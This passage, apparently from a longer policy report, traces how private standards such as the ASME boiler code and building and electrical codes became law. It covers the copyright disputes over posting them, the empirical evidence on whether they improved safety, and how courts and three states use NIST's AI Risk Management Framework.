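California's 1917 boiler orders reproduced the whole ASME code, with a note that ASME had copyrighted it in 1915. The 1925 orders, which Cook quotes, instead stated that the code "is hereby made a part of these Orders" and listed a special California edition at $1.30 plus postage, roughly $25 in today's money. Another section of the code cost 70 cents more.

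Citing the code presumably saved the state a lot of printing, since ASME's single small book had grown to at least six sections. But anyone who wanted a full copy of the law now had to buy the code separately and know which edition the state meant. A publisher who wanted to reprint the code had to find out whether ASME still owned the text.

### What a federal agency has to do

Federal agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and cannot enforce an unpublished rule against people who did not actually know about it. *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, Bremer's guide for law teachers, explains how a 1966 provision, now part of the Freedom of Information Act, lets agencies avoid printing everything. An outside document counts as published once a rule names it, provided the Director of the Federal Register approves and the document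 is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby".

Approval depends mostly on paperwork. Under the Office of the Federal Register's regulations, the agency must summarise the standard and explain how people can get it, both when it proposes the rule and when it issues the final version. It must request approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, and file a copy of the standard with the office. The rule must use the words "incorporated by reference", identify the document by title, date, edition and publisher, and make clear that following the standard is mandatory.

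The regulations do not define "reasonably available". The law professor Peter Strauss and others petitioned the office to change this, as he recounts in *We Decline to Define 'Reasonably Available'* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). They argued that agencies had originally cited standards to save paper, that the internet had removed this reason, and that a standard with the force of law should now be free to read online.

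The Office of the Federal Register (2014), in *Incorporation by Reference*, refused to require free access to incorporated standards. It thought Congress had not given it that power, and that such a requirement might force agencies to write their own standards, contrary to the 1995 statute that tells them to prefer private ones. It also saw no way to enforce the requirement, because if a standards body later took its text offline, the office could add an editorial note but could not remove another agency's rule. These are good reasons for a small publishing office not to act, but they don't settle what Congress should do.

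The office also declined to define the "class of persons affected", though it suggested that the phrase might cover only those who have to comply. Nina Mendelson, another law professor, has argued that this is too narrow, because the people a rule protects need to read it too. A family living beside a gas pipeline has no duties under the pipeline rules but has an interest in whether they are strict enough.

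Pipeline rules also show how much access can cost. Bremer found in a 2015 study that about 66 per cent of the standards cited in federal pipeline safety regulations were free to read online. The median price of a copy was $112, the most expensive cost $630, and a complete set cost $9,477.85. That is a minor expense for a pipeline company but might be a significant one for a residents' group. The alternative to buying is to visit a reading room, usually in Washington, DC.

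### Why the edition matters

A federal rule that cites a standard makes only the approved edition binding. If the standards body revises the text, the old edition remains the law until the agency publishes a notice, amends its rule and files a copy of the new edition. Companies and courts can therefore establish exactly what the law required on a given day. But the law falls behind the standard, and this delay could matter more for AI than it did for boilers.

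A legislature could avoid the delay by making each new edition binding automatically, but then a private committee could change the law without any public official voting on it. Many state constitutions reserve lawmaking to the legislature, and people who face penalties or lose benefits under a private text have challenged such laws on that ground.

A section of Kansas's 1911 fire-prevention act provided that "All electric wiring shall be in accordance with the national electrical code," without naming an edition. Prosecutors charged theatre operators with failing to enclose their wiring in conduit or armoured cable. A trial court threw out the charges, and the state lost its appeal to the Kansas Supreme Court in *104 Kan. 141* (1919), better known as *State v. Crawford*. A later opinion by the Kansas Attorney General explains that the legislature had unlawfully given a private body the power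 to develop and change the code. An annotation in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *31-105* adds that the provision was too uncertain. The legislature did not repeal the section until 1972.

The same objection succeeded in Pennsylvania in 2017. Doctors there had to rate injured workers' impairments using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A rating below 50 per cent could limit a worker to 500 weeks of partial-disability benefits. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law, and the association had issued two more by the time of the case. Each new edition brought a new method of rating claimants (WorkCompWriter, 2019). A divided state supreme court struck the provision down in *Protz* (WorkCompWriter, 2017). The legislature then passed a replacement that named the sixth edition, and a state court upheld it.

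Other courts have been more permissive. In 1996, New Mexico's supreme court allowed a law with the same wording as Pennsylvania's, noting that many jurisdictions let a statute rely on a private organisation's standards even when the organisation revises them periodically. The dissent in *Protz* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2017) cited that decision and argued that the legislature had already made the basic policy choices.

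The disagreement is partly about whether a new edition just updates technical detail. An edition that corrects the assumed strength of a type of steel probably does. But when the electrical code began to require arc-fault breakers in bedrooms, it made new homes more expensive in exchange for an uncertain reduction in fires, and people elect legislators to make that kind of choice. If a law names a dated edition, officials can at least reject all or part of the next one, as Iowa's officials did with some of the wiring rules.

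### OSHA's shortcut and the preference for private standards

The largest early use of private standards in federal law came with the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It created OSHA, which had to regulate most American employers but started with few rules of its own. Congress gave the agency two years to adopt existing national consensus standards without the notice and comment that new rules normally require. In May 1971 OSHA adopted a large batch, many from ANSI and the NFPA. It reprinted some and incorporated others by reference.

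The committees had written these documents as voluntary guidance, and many clauses said what an employer "should" do. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in some of these clauses. Kennecott Copper, a mining company, contested one of the changed clauses, and in 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could not enforce it. The shortcut let OSHA adopt standards only as the committees had approved them, so OSHA had to use the ordinary procedure to turn advice into a duty. OSHA later withdrew many advisory clauses. Under its current regulations, when OSHA incorporates a standard by reference, only the mandatory provisions, such as those that use "shall", are binding.

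The OSHA episode shows a risk in turning voluntary standards into law. A committee can recommend an ideal practice without working out whether every small workshop could follow it, because a workshop that can't will ignore the advice. The committee's members might have voted differently if they had known that inspectors would enforce the recommendation with fines.

Congress later stated a preference for private standards in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which covers every federal agency and has no such deadline. Circular A-119, which explains how to apply the Act, also tells agencies to "observe and protect the rights of the copyright holder", as the president of the NFPA reminded Congress (Pauley (2026), in *Statement of Jim Pauley*). An agency that follows both will often adopt a binding rule that it may not print without permission.

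In January 2018 a NIST database listed more than 17,000 incorporations in federal regulations, according to Bremer. By August 2026 NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* had 20,071 records covering 8,463 different standards, since several rules can cite the same document. Pauley gives a higher figure of more than 23,000 references to private standards, without explaining the count. The database leaves out some very large categories, such as aircraft repair directives and state air-quality plans. But NIST describes it as a "historical collection" that includes standards written by government, so the number of private standards now in force may be lower. None of these figures includes state and city law, where most building and wiring codes take effect.

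### Who owns the words

American courts have long held that judges and legislators cannot copyright what they write in their official roles. Courts have found it harder to decide whether a text written by private engineers keeps its copyright once a government adopts it. The Congressional Research Service reviews the first important cases, which reached different results. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the American Medical Association keep its copyright in a list of medical procedure codes, although a federal agency required doctors to use the codes on Medicare and Medicaid forms. The court accepted standards bodies' warnings that they could not continue without copyright, and it saw no evidence that anyone had trouble getting the list.

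Five years later another appeals court reached the opposite result for building codes. Peter Veeck had posted a model code on a non-commercial website, identifying it as the building law of two Texas towns. The Southern Building Code Congress, which wrote the code, demanded that he remove it. The court ruled for Veeck in 2002, with six judges dissenting, and held that "as law, the model codes enter the public domain". It reasoned that the law cannot be privately owned, and that the wording of an enacted code is a fact that can be expressed only one way.

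The Southern Building Code Congress could still copyright its model codes as models, but once a town enacted one, anyone in that court's region could copy the enacted code. Gordon Knight later took advantage of this by moving the business to Texas after losing a copyright case in Canada for selling a version of the Canadian Electrical Code. The Canadian standards body sued again, and in 2024 the same appeals court ruled for Knight because of *Veeck*.

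The U.S. Supreme Court came close to answering this question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal texts online, had posted Georgia's official code and its annotations, which summarise court decisions and other background. A private publisher had written the annotations under contract to an arm of the legislature. By five votes to four, the Court held that Georgia could not copyright them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "no one can own the law", which public-access groups have quoted ever since. But the rule depends on who the author is, and the Court treated the legislature as the author of the annotations. Standards bodies point out that their authors are private committees, and the later federal decisions that addressed the point have agreed.

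The standards bodies have nevertheless lost most of these later cases, because copyright law allows "fair use". To decide whether copying is fair, a court weighs its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 after it posted thousands of their standards. In 2022 a trial court examined 217 of them and found fair use for 184, including every one that a government had incorporated word for word. The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in 2023. It thought free copies would probably reduce sales, but the evidence of actual losses was unclear, and the other factors favoured Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that was telling people what the law was.

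A company that makes money from the texts has a weaker case. UpCodes, a start-up, lets anyone with an account read building codes for free and charges for extra tools. The NFPA sued it, and in 2024 a California court refused to rule in UpCodes' favour before trial, partly because UpCodes had not shown that its copying did not harm the NFPA's sales. The two sides then settled.

UpCodes did better against ASTM, in a dispute over ten ASTM standards that the U.S. Copyright Office summarises in *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The 2018 International Building Code cites the standards, and Philadelphia has adopted that code, so they indirectly became law there. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, but UpCodes still shows the older versions that the 2018 code cites. On 7 April 2026, an appeals court ruled that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence,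 according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026). One reason was that nobody had shown whether free copies of old editions reduced sales of new ones.

The court ruled only on whether UpCodes had to remove the standards while the case continued, and better evidence of lost sales could change the result. *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, from the copyright owners' group Copyright Alliance, argues that the court got the law wrong because a copier should not be able to justify verbatim copying just by claiming a lofty purpose. For now, a standards body can own a valid copyright in an adopted standard and still be unable to stop others from posting it.

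### Who should pay for the drafting

The NFPA says it takes no money from the industries its standards affect and no government money for writing them. It has more than 250 technical committees, which hold hundreds of multi-day meetings a year. Committee members are unpaid, but the NFPA pays for staff, editing and meetings, largely by selling and licensing its texts. Pauley told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that professionals pay less than $170 for the 900-page electrical code, and that anyone can read the incorporated standards online for free. He argued that without income from sales and licensing, either taxpayers or the industries with the most at stake would have to pay, and that industry funding would compromise the standards.

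This is the strongest part of the funding argument. Steel makers could pack an NFPA meeting even though they did not pay for the committee's work, and a body that depended on their contributions would find it harder to refuse them. But income from sales does not guarantee independence, since the ICC sells its codes and still reserved committee seats for home builders.

Jonathan Band, who represented library associations at the same hearing, doubted that the drafting of standards would stop without copyright (Band (2026), in *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*). He argued that companies would still have a reason to take part, because they prefer standards they helped write to rules from a government agency, and that standards bodies could keep selling explanatory material that no government had adopted. Band may be right that industry would still take part,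 but this does not answer Pauley's worry about who would pay the staff.

Neither side has produced the figures that would settle this. In the UpCodes case, the judges wrote that they had "no insight into what percentage of revenue" ASTM earned from standards incorporated into law. A body that mostly sells new editions might lose little if the old ones were free, but one whose main product is an adopted code could lose a lot.

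Pauley also calls the access problem "manufactured", because nobody in the lawsuits has identified a person who suffered from being unable to read a standard. Band cites a survey in which law libraries helped 70,500 people a month who were representing themselves in court, but that shows demand for legal information, not for technical standards in particular. The better argument is that a free read-only page may not let a tenants' group download the rules, translate them or send them to a neighbour, and may require readers to accept the publisher's terms first. Strauss and Mendelson are also concerned about people who want to criticise a proposed rule before it binds anyone, and such critics are unlikely to be injured parties in a copyright case. In Europe, Public.Resource.Org won a 2024 ruling from the EU's highest court that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several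 harmonised standards.

Congress has considered a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, in several sessions. Under the bill, a standards body would keep its copyright after incorporation if it let people read the incorporated text online for free. It would not have to let them print or download the text, and it could require them to open an account. The bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024. Four senators reintroduced it on 19 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026), and Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 4072* listed the House version as still in committee that summer. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if the bill passes, people who post standards could still rely on fair use and constitutional arguments.

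The bill has split the standards bodies. The NFPA supports it, but ASME's general counsel told the April hearing that it could threaten the society's existence (Delli Venneri (2026), in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri*). A single local official could cite an ASME standard without asking ASME, which would then have to give the text away or lose its copyright. Delli Venneri argued that the bill suits organisations that write codes like laws and want them adopted, while ASME writes for industry. His argument is reasonable for a standard on screw threads but less convincing for the boiler code, since by 1916 ASME had given the states that adopted the code their own conference committee.

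Band proposes that governments again publish the standards they adopt, as California did in 1917, but online. An agency would first ask the standards body for a free licence. If the body refused, the agency could pay for a licence, use a different body's standard, or publish the text anyway and pay compensation. Copyright in the adopted part would then end. Band expects most bodies to grant a free licence because they want governments to adopt their work, but ASME's testimony suggests that some would ask for a lot of money. The public could copy the text freely, and taxpayers would bear some of the costs that electricians and boiler makers now pay.

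## Whether the codes made people safer, and what they cost

Boiler accidents kill far fewer Americans than they did a century ago, but the decline alone does not show that the codes caused it. Cook reports that in the early 1900s there were 13,000 to 14,000 serious boiler accidents a year, including 300 to 400 violent explosions, and that they killed 400 to 500 people a year and injured 700 to 800. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* gives the National Board's figures for 2000: seven deaths from burner failure, one from faulty design or fabrication, and six that were still unexplained.

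Better steel, welded seams and insurers' inspections would have prevented some explosions even without a code. Factories also replaced steam engines with electric motors, which could have cut deaths without making boilers safer. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how many boilers were in service each year, which the accident totals don't include. The totals also count different kinds of events. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' total of 2,686 accidents for 2000 includes failures of other pressure vessels, and *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (National Board, 1997) explains that an "incident" need not be a catastrophic failure.

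The causes of recent accidents are more informative. From 1992 to 1996 the leading causes were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, which a construction code can do little to prevent. Design failures were rare, which could mean that the code worked or that steel and welding improved without it. These explanations overlap, because the code helped bring better materials and methods to ordinary boiler shops.

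Comparing states that regulated boilers early with states that did so late would be better evidence. Massachusetts had boiler rules in 1908, while South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding" but offers no figures and no such comparison. The comparison would mostly test the effect of inspection rather than of the design rules, because manufacturers who built to the code for 40 states presumably sold the same boilers in the others, giving states without a law many of the same benefits.

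### Two steamboat laws

The best statistical evidence on boiler rules comes from federal laws for steamboats, which predate ASME's code by more than sixty years. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers fell by about 90 per cent between 1825 and 1852, before the country had any effective regulation. Builders and crews were learning by experience, and a new pump kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened.

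Congress had passed a safety law in 1838 that required inspections but set no criteria for them, and inspectors earned their income from the $5 fee that each owner paid. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from this law. The 1852 act was much stricter. It limited boilers' working pressure to 110 psi and required federal inspectors to test each boiler with water every year at one and a half times its working pressure. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots.

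To estimate the second law's effect, the researchers projected the earlier trend forward, adjusting for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged about 63 per cent below the projection. The gap was 77 per cent in the first year and 42 per cent in the last, so the law may have brought forward some improvements that were coming anyway. The new pump and better water gauges also spread at about the same time, and the researchers had no river without the law for comparison. Still, the effect weakened or disappeared when they tried starting dates other than 1852. The law probably saved lives, and the failure of the 1838 law suggests that a duty to inspect achieves little if inspectors have no test to apply and depend on the owner for their income.

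Federal inspection of railway locomotives had a similar early success. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, found that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though at a high cost, and that safety stopped improving after 1932.

### Florida's wind code

Researchers have much better data on houses. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) uses ten years of insurance records to compare homes built before and after Florida replaced its local codes with a statewide one. The Journalist's Resource, describing an earlier draft in *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, reports that the records covered about one in eight Florida homes and 593,663 claims. The researchers adjusted for the strength and duration of the wind in 18 storms, so that newer homes in calm counties would not make the code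 look more effective than it was.

In The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster*, the same researchers report that homes built to the new code suffered 53 per cent less damage, or 72 per cent less when they include the newer homes that never made a claim. They estimate savings of about $6 for each $1 of added building cost.

That ratio is less certain than the reduction in damage. Different samples of the data gave ratios from 2.67 to 7.93, and the earlier draft reported 2.37 over fifty years. The benefits exceed the costs in all of these calculations, but a legislator choosing between this code and another use of the money would want a narrower range.

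In this comparison, the effect of the code is also hard to separate from the effect of the house's age. A home built in 2003 had a nearly new roof when the 2004 hurricanes hit, and would probably have done better than a home from 1985 under any code. Kotchen (2015) faced the same problem with Florida's energy code in *Do Building Energy Codes Have a Lasting Effect on Energy Consumption?* An earlier study of the same homes had found savings in both electricity and gas, but only the gas savings lasted when more years of data were added.

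*Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, by Wolf and Takeuchi, largely avoids the problem by comparing homes of nearly the same age. To find homes damaged by Hurricane Irma in 2017, they searched aerial and satellite images for the blue tarpaulins that owners put over damaged roofs, and added homes that had received a roofing permit within a year of the storm. By then even the newer homes were at least a decade old.

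| Area | Code that changed | Damaged homes, last three years of old code | Damaged homes, first four years of new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee County | Statewide code, 2001 edition | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Counties that had used the Standard Building Code | Statewide code, 2001 edition | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Counties under the South Florida code | 1996 revision | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The researchers then checked for a sudden drop in damage at the start of the new code, beyond any gradual trend with age. In Lee County the damaged roof area fell by 27 to 45 per cent, depending on the method. This is better evidence than the insurance study, although it can't separate the effect of the code's text from that of stricter enforcement, since Florida had also tightened its control of inspectors.

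The largest reduction in wind damage seems to have come from the first strict code. The 2004 edition brought a further small drop, and the 2007 and 2010 editions had little or no measurable effect, though they may have improved other things.

Modern homes also did well in Hurricane Ian in 2022. IBHS, the insurers' research institute, examined 455 single-family homes built to the modern code and found no structural damage from wind. It left out areas where the storm surge had destroyed buildings, so the result doesn't show how well the homes withstood flooding.

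### Estimates from engineering models

The most quoted figure for building codes is a saving of $11 for every $1 spent, from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020). *Mitigation Saves* compares estimated future losses for buildings that meet the 2018 model codes with those for buildings designed to the rules of about 1990. The ratio is 12 to 1 for earthquakes, 10 to 1 for hurricane winds and 6 to 1 for river floods.

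Both sets of buildings face the same assumed hazards, so differences in age or location can't distort the comparison. But the method assumes much of what a study of real damage would test, including that builders follow the code and that a stronger roof connection holds as well in a storm as it should. The estimate is most useful for earthquakes, which are too rare in any one place for researchers to wait for real damage to study.

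Most of this evidence concerns property. The institute's $5.6 billion of hurricane savings consists of repairs, insurance costs, living expenses and lost business. Like that figure, the Florida insurance study leaves out deaths and injuries. These studies do not estimate how many lives the codes saved, though a house that keeps its roof is presumably safer to be in.

### Wildfire and flood rules

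California's wildfire codes provide the strongest evidence, because researchers could compare newer and older homes both where the codes applied and where they did not. The state required fire-resistant roofs in the most dangerous areas from the mid-1990s and added rules on walls, windows and vents in 2008. For *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2021) collected records of 55,408 homes inside 112 wildfires in five western states and compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire.

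Where the state enforced its codes directly, newer homes were much more likely to survive than older ones. In places without such codes, newer homes had no statistically clear advantage, so age alone cannot explain the difference. Subtracting the change in places without the codes from the change in places with them gives a reduction of 13 percentage points in the chance of destruction, in an area where about 35 per cent of the older homes in a fire burned down. A home that met the code also lowered the risk to a neighbouring house within ten metres by about 2.5 points. Both findings remain in the final version, Baylis and Boomhower (2026).

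Several national programmes encouraged owners in places without codes to fireproof their homes voluntarily, so the 13 points measure what a binding rule added to persuasion. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a mandatory standard against a voluntary one.

Flood rules had less consistent results. When Lee County joined the federal flood insurance programme in 1984, it replaced its own coastal building code with the programme's. *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* (Dehring and Halek, 2014) examines 264 homes on the county's barrier islands after Hurricane Charley in 2004. In the zone with the looser federal requirements, damaged homes built under the new code had almost 57 per cent more damage than similar damaged homes built under the old one.

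The likely reason is that the federal code was weaker there. The researchers could compare the two codes for 98 homes in that zone, and the federal code set a minimum height one to four feet lower for 63 of them. It also allowed shallower foundations for some. The sample is small and comes from one storm, but it illustrates how a uniform code can make a place less safe when it replaces stricter local rules.

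The federal rules seem to have helped across Florida as a whole, where most places presumably had no strict coastal code to lose. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, compared areas on either side of the regulatory boundary and estimated that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60 per cent. A quarter of the reduction came from people building elsewhere.

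### What fire data can show about wiring

Wiring has the weakest evidence of the three, although it has the longest-running national code. The insurers' early count of mill fires shows why they wanted rules, but judging whether the rules worked would require a later count of similar mills. The National Institute of Building Sciences did not include electrical fires in its estimates.

Fire departments can count fires and try to identify the cause, often from burnt remains, but they can't count the fires that arc-fault breakers prevent. To measure the breakers' benefit, researchers would need to know which homes have them and compare fire rates among homes of the same age with and without them, as Baylis and Boomhower did for wildfires. Comparing new homes with old ones would overstate the benefit, because old wiring catches fire more often anyway.

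According to the federal figures used to justify the requirement, wiring fires destroyed $646 million of property each year, or about $6.50 for each of roughly 100 million American homes. If the devices prevented half of these fires, as forecast, they would save an average home a little over $3 a year in property damage, and a new home less. These savings would not cover even the later extra cost of $200 to $400 within the equipment's normal lifetime. The case for the rule therefore depends on how many deaths and injuries it prevents, an estimate that relies on the fire counts that home builders dispute.

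### What the codes cost

Florida's code added about $1.66 per square foot, or $3,254 for an average new home, according to the Journalist's Resource. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that three decades of improvements in disaster resistance added only about 1 per cent to construction costs. Estimates for wildfire rules vary much more. Baylis and Boomhower used $15,660 a home, while figures from the home builders' research arm ranged from $7,868 to $29,429. Another estimate put the added cost at zero because the fire-resistant siding was cheaper than the usual kind.

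Building a new home to the wildfire code costs $15,660. For a home with one close neighbour, this pays for itself if the chance of a serious wildfire is at least 0.39 per cent each year. Where the risk is lower, whether it pays for itself depends on what else one counts, such as savings on firefighting. Bringing an existing home up to the code costs about $62,760 and makes sense only where the danger is extreme. This supports the old practice of applying new rules mainly to new construction, even though that practice leaves the most dangerous buildings in use.

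These estimates cover materials and labour but not the losses from keeping products off the market. For example, customers who would have chosen plastic conduit had to pay for steel in the years before the electrical code accepted plastic. Local building codes similarly excluded plasterboard and plastic pipe. A full account would subtract these losses from the benefits.

A code can also stay too strict after the technology improves. Until ASME lowered its factor of safety in the late 1990s, its boiler formula could require plate about 14 per cent thicker than it does now. Design and testing had improved for decades while buyers kept paying for the extra metal.

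Other rules failed because they required the wrong thing. Under the 1852 steamboat act, the Treasury Department introduced the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats as a failure of scientific technology. Announcing a rule in advance can also backfire. Florida moved a coastal building line inland in 1991, and Dehring and Halek found that, in their sample, all 23 of that year's permits on the seaward side came before the deadline.

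### What made the effects measurable

The Florida and California studies could measure the codes' effects because they compared thousands of similar houses. Researchers studying a handful of frontier AI models would not have a sample that large. The houses also failed often. Wildfires destroyed 39 per cent of the homes in Baylis and Boomhower's data, so a fall of 13 percentage points stood out. If only one home in 10,000 had burned down, the same proportional improvement would have been almost impossible to detect.

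Measuring a code's effect also required records of losses that someone had kept for another purpose. Insurers kept records of the claims they paid, and county assessors tracked destroyed homes to adjust property taxes. Researchers could match both kinds of record to the year a home was built, and so to the code in force at the time. Newspapers and shipping directories recorded steamboat explosions, but historians didn't combine those records with estimates of traffic until more than a century later.

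Finally, the rules have to differ between places or change on a known date. Manufacturers and code writers want uniform rules, but if every state adopts the same code at the same time, researchers have no states left to compare. Iowa, which dropped its arc-fault rule for new houses in 2026 and may soon restore it, could provide a small test for wiring. Researchers could compare houses built during the gap with ones built just before and after, if fire investigators record each house's age and breaker type.

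## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in courts and statutes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the main American framework for AI risk, would be much harder to test than Florida's wind code. It lists steps organisations should take to manage risk, but sets no maximum level of risk for an AI system. NIST left the question of whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy to future work. Legislators in Colorado, Texas and Montana wrote it into law anyway, and lawyers expect courts to rely on it too.

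### What the framework asks for

Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST drafted it itself rather than delegating to a private committee, but held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It published the final version in January 2023.

The framework lists 72 recommended outcomes in four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an employer wants to use software that ranks job applicants. Under "govern", its senior managers take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, train staff and keep an inventory of the company's AI systems. Under "map", the employer writes down what the software is for, whom it could harm and how much risk it will accept, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under "measure", it tests the software before using it and regularly afterwards, and records any risks it can't measure. Under "manage",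 it decides which risks matter most, chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and makes sure it has a way to switch the software off.

The closest thing to a safety requirement in the framework is an outcome under "measure". The organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, under "map", whereas ASME sets the factor of safety that boiler makers must use. Two employers could both follow the framework, find that the same software wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants, and reach opposite decisions about using it.

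Organisations can also choose which outcomes to pursue. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and some users may select only certain categories.

NIST left out numbers because experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and because a company can game a simple measure. A system may also behave differently in a laboratory and in use, and the acceptable level of risk depends on what the system does. NIST concedes that where nobody has worked out what risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not yet be much use. Leaving out numbers is sensible for an agency offering advice, but it causes more trouble when a legislature treats the advice as a test that a company can pass.

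So far NIST has mostly added companion documents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main web page, lists a Generative AI Profile from July 2024, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The core text is still version 1.0, though NIST is revising it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), an online edition, notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the framework's categories is about diversity, so the revision will probably change the framework's substance as well as its wording.

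### A standard that companies can be certified against

NIST does not certify that a company follows its framework. A company that wants a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023. As with ISO 14001, the environmental standard, the company sets up policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and an outside auditor checks that they exist and that people follow them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors, and a timeline that Schlenoff presented to an ANSI conference dates it to 2025.

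The certificate covers how the company manages AI and gives little information about how well any particular model performs. A certified company could assess a model's risks, record them, accept them and release a model that harms people.

Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, classes both documents as process standards, which a company can follow superficially. Standards that specify outcomes, however, can be hard to audit and easy to game. Schiff adds that even ISO's technical reports on testing AI for robustness and bias often do not set exact thresholds. Drafters would therefore have found few numbers to copy from existing standards.

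### How negligence law uses a voluntary standard

A person harmed by an AI system could sue for negligence even without a special AI law. They would have to prove, among other things, that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts let both sides present evidence of custom, meaning what the industry normally does. A published standard is useful evidence because it shows what experts considered good practice before the accident.

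However, custom does not settle the case. The best-known decision on this point involved the *T.J. Hooper*, one of two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires.

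An AI developer that follows NIST's framework is in a better position in court than one that ignores it, but a jury could still find that every developer should have been doing more. A plaintiff can also use the framework, by arguing that the developer skipped something NIST recommends.

Fryc goes further in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The decisions Fryc cites on how courts treat industry standards don't show this. They include cases against a school district, a cruise line and makers of cars and tyres, and all of them predate the NIST framework. They are good evidence of how a court would probably treat the framework. The article also cites a recent suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but as an example of plaintiffs arguing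 that a chatbot is a defective product.

If courts treat AI systems as products, an injured person may not need to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning. Most states let juries consider industry standards in these cases. Fryc's claim that following widely adopted standards can decide most such cases seems too strong, since the source the article cites says only that many states allow standards as evidence.

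Meeting industry standards can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. But the article lists cases in which companies met the standards and still had to pay punitive damages. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and another company knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone.

The second example is a problem for users of NIST's framework, because NIST asks them to write down the risks that remain after they have done what they can. A developer that follows the framework carefully will have a file listing the dangers it knew about and chose to accept. A jury could see that file as evidence that the developer took safety seriously, but also as evidence that it knew exactly what might happen and went ahead.

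The framework is less useful to a plaintiff who needs to name a missing precaution. In *T.J. Hooper*, the precaution was a radio, and a lawyer could show that it would have picked up the warning. The framework rarely names anything so specific. One of its more useful outcomes for this purpose is that organisations use public incident reports when they estimate the likelihood of harm. If newspapers had reported the same failure in a similar product, a developer that never checked for such reports would have trouble explaining why.

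### What three states did with it

State legislators have used the framework in different ways, as the table shows.

| Law | Role of the framework | Who enforces the law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Companies using high-risk AI had to run a risk programme aligned with it or a recognised alternative. Compliance also formed part of a defence. | Attorney general | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
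| Texas, 2025 | Substantial compliance with the Generative AI Profile, or a recognised alternative, opens one route to a defence. | Attorney general, and in some cases licensing agencies | In force since January 2026 |
| Montana, 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI must consider it, or a recognised alternative, when they write a risk policy. | The section names nobody | Enacted |

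Colorado's law was the most demanding. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an official summary, it covered AI systems used in important decisions about consumers. Developers and deployers, the companies that used these systems, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact, review the system every year and offer people a way to appeal. Their risk management programmes had to align with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar, which made these voluntary documents part of a legal duty.

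The same law offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation, for example through its own testing, and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework or a recognised alternative. But FindLaw's *Enforcement by attorney general* (2025) shows that the defence applied only in actions brought by the attorney general. Someone who sued for discrimination under another law could still win, even if the company had followed the framework closely.

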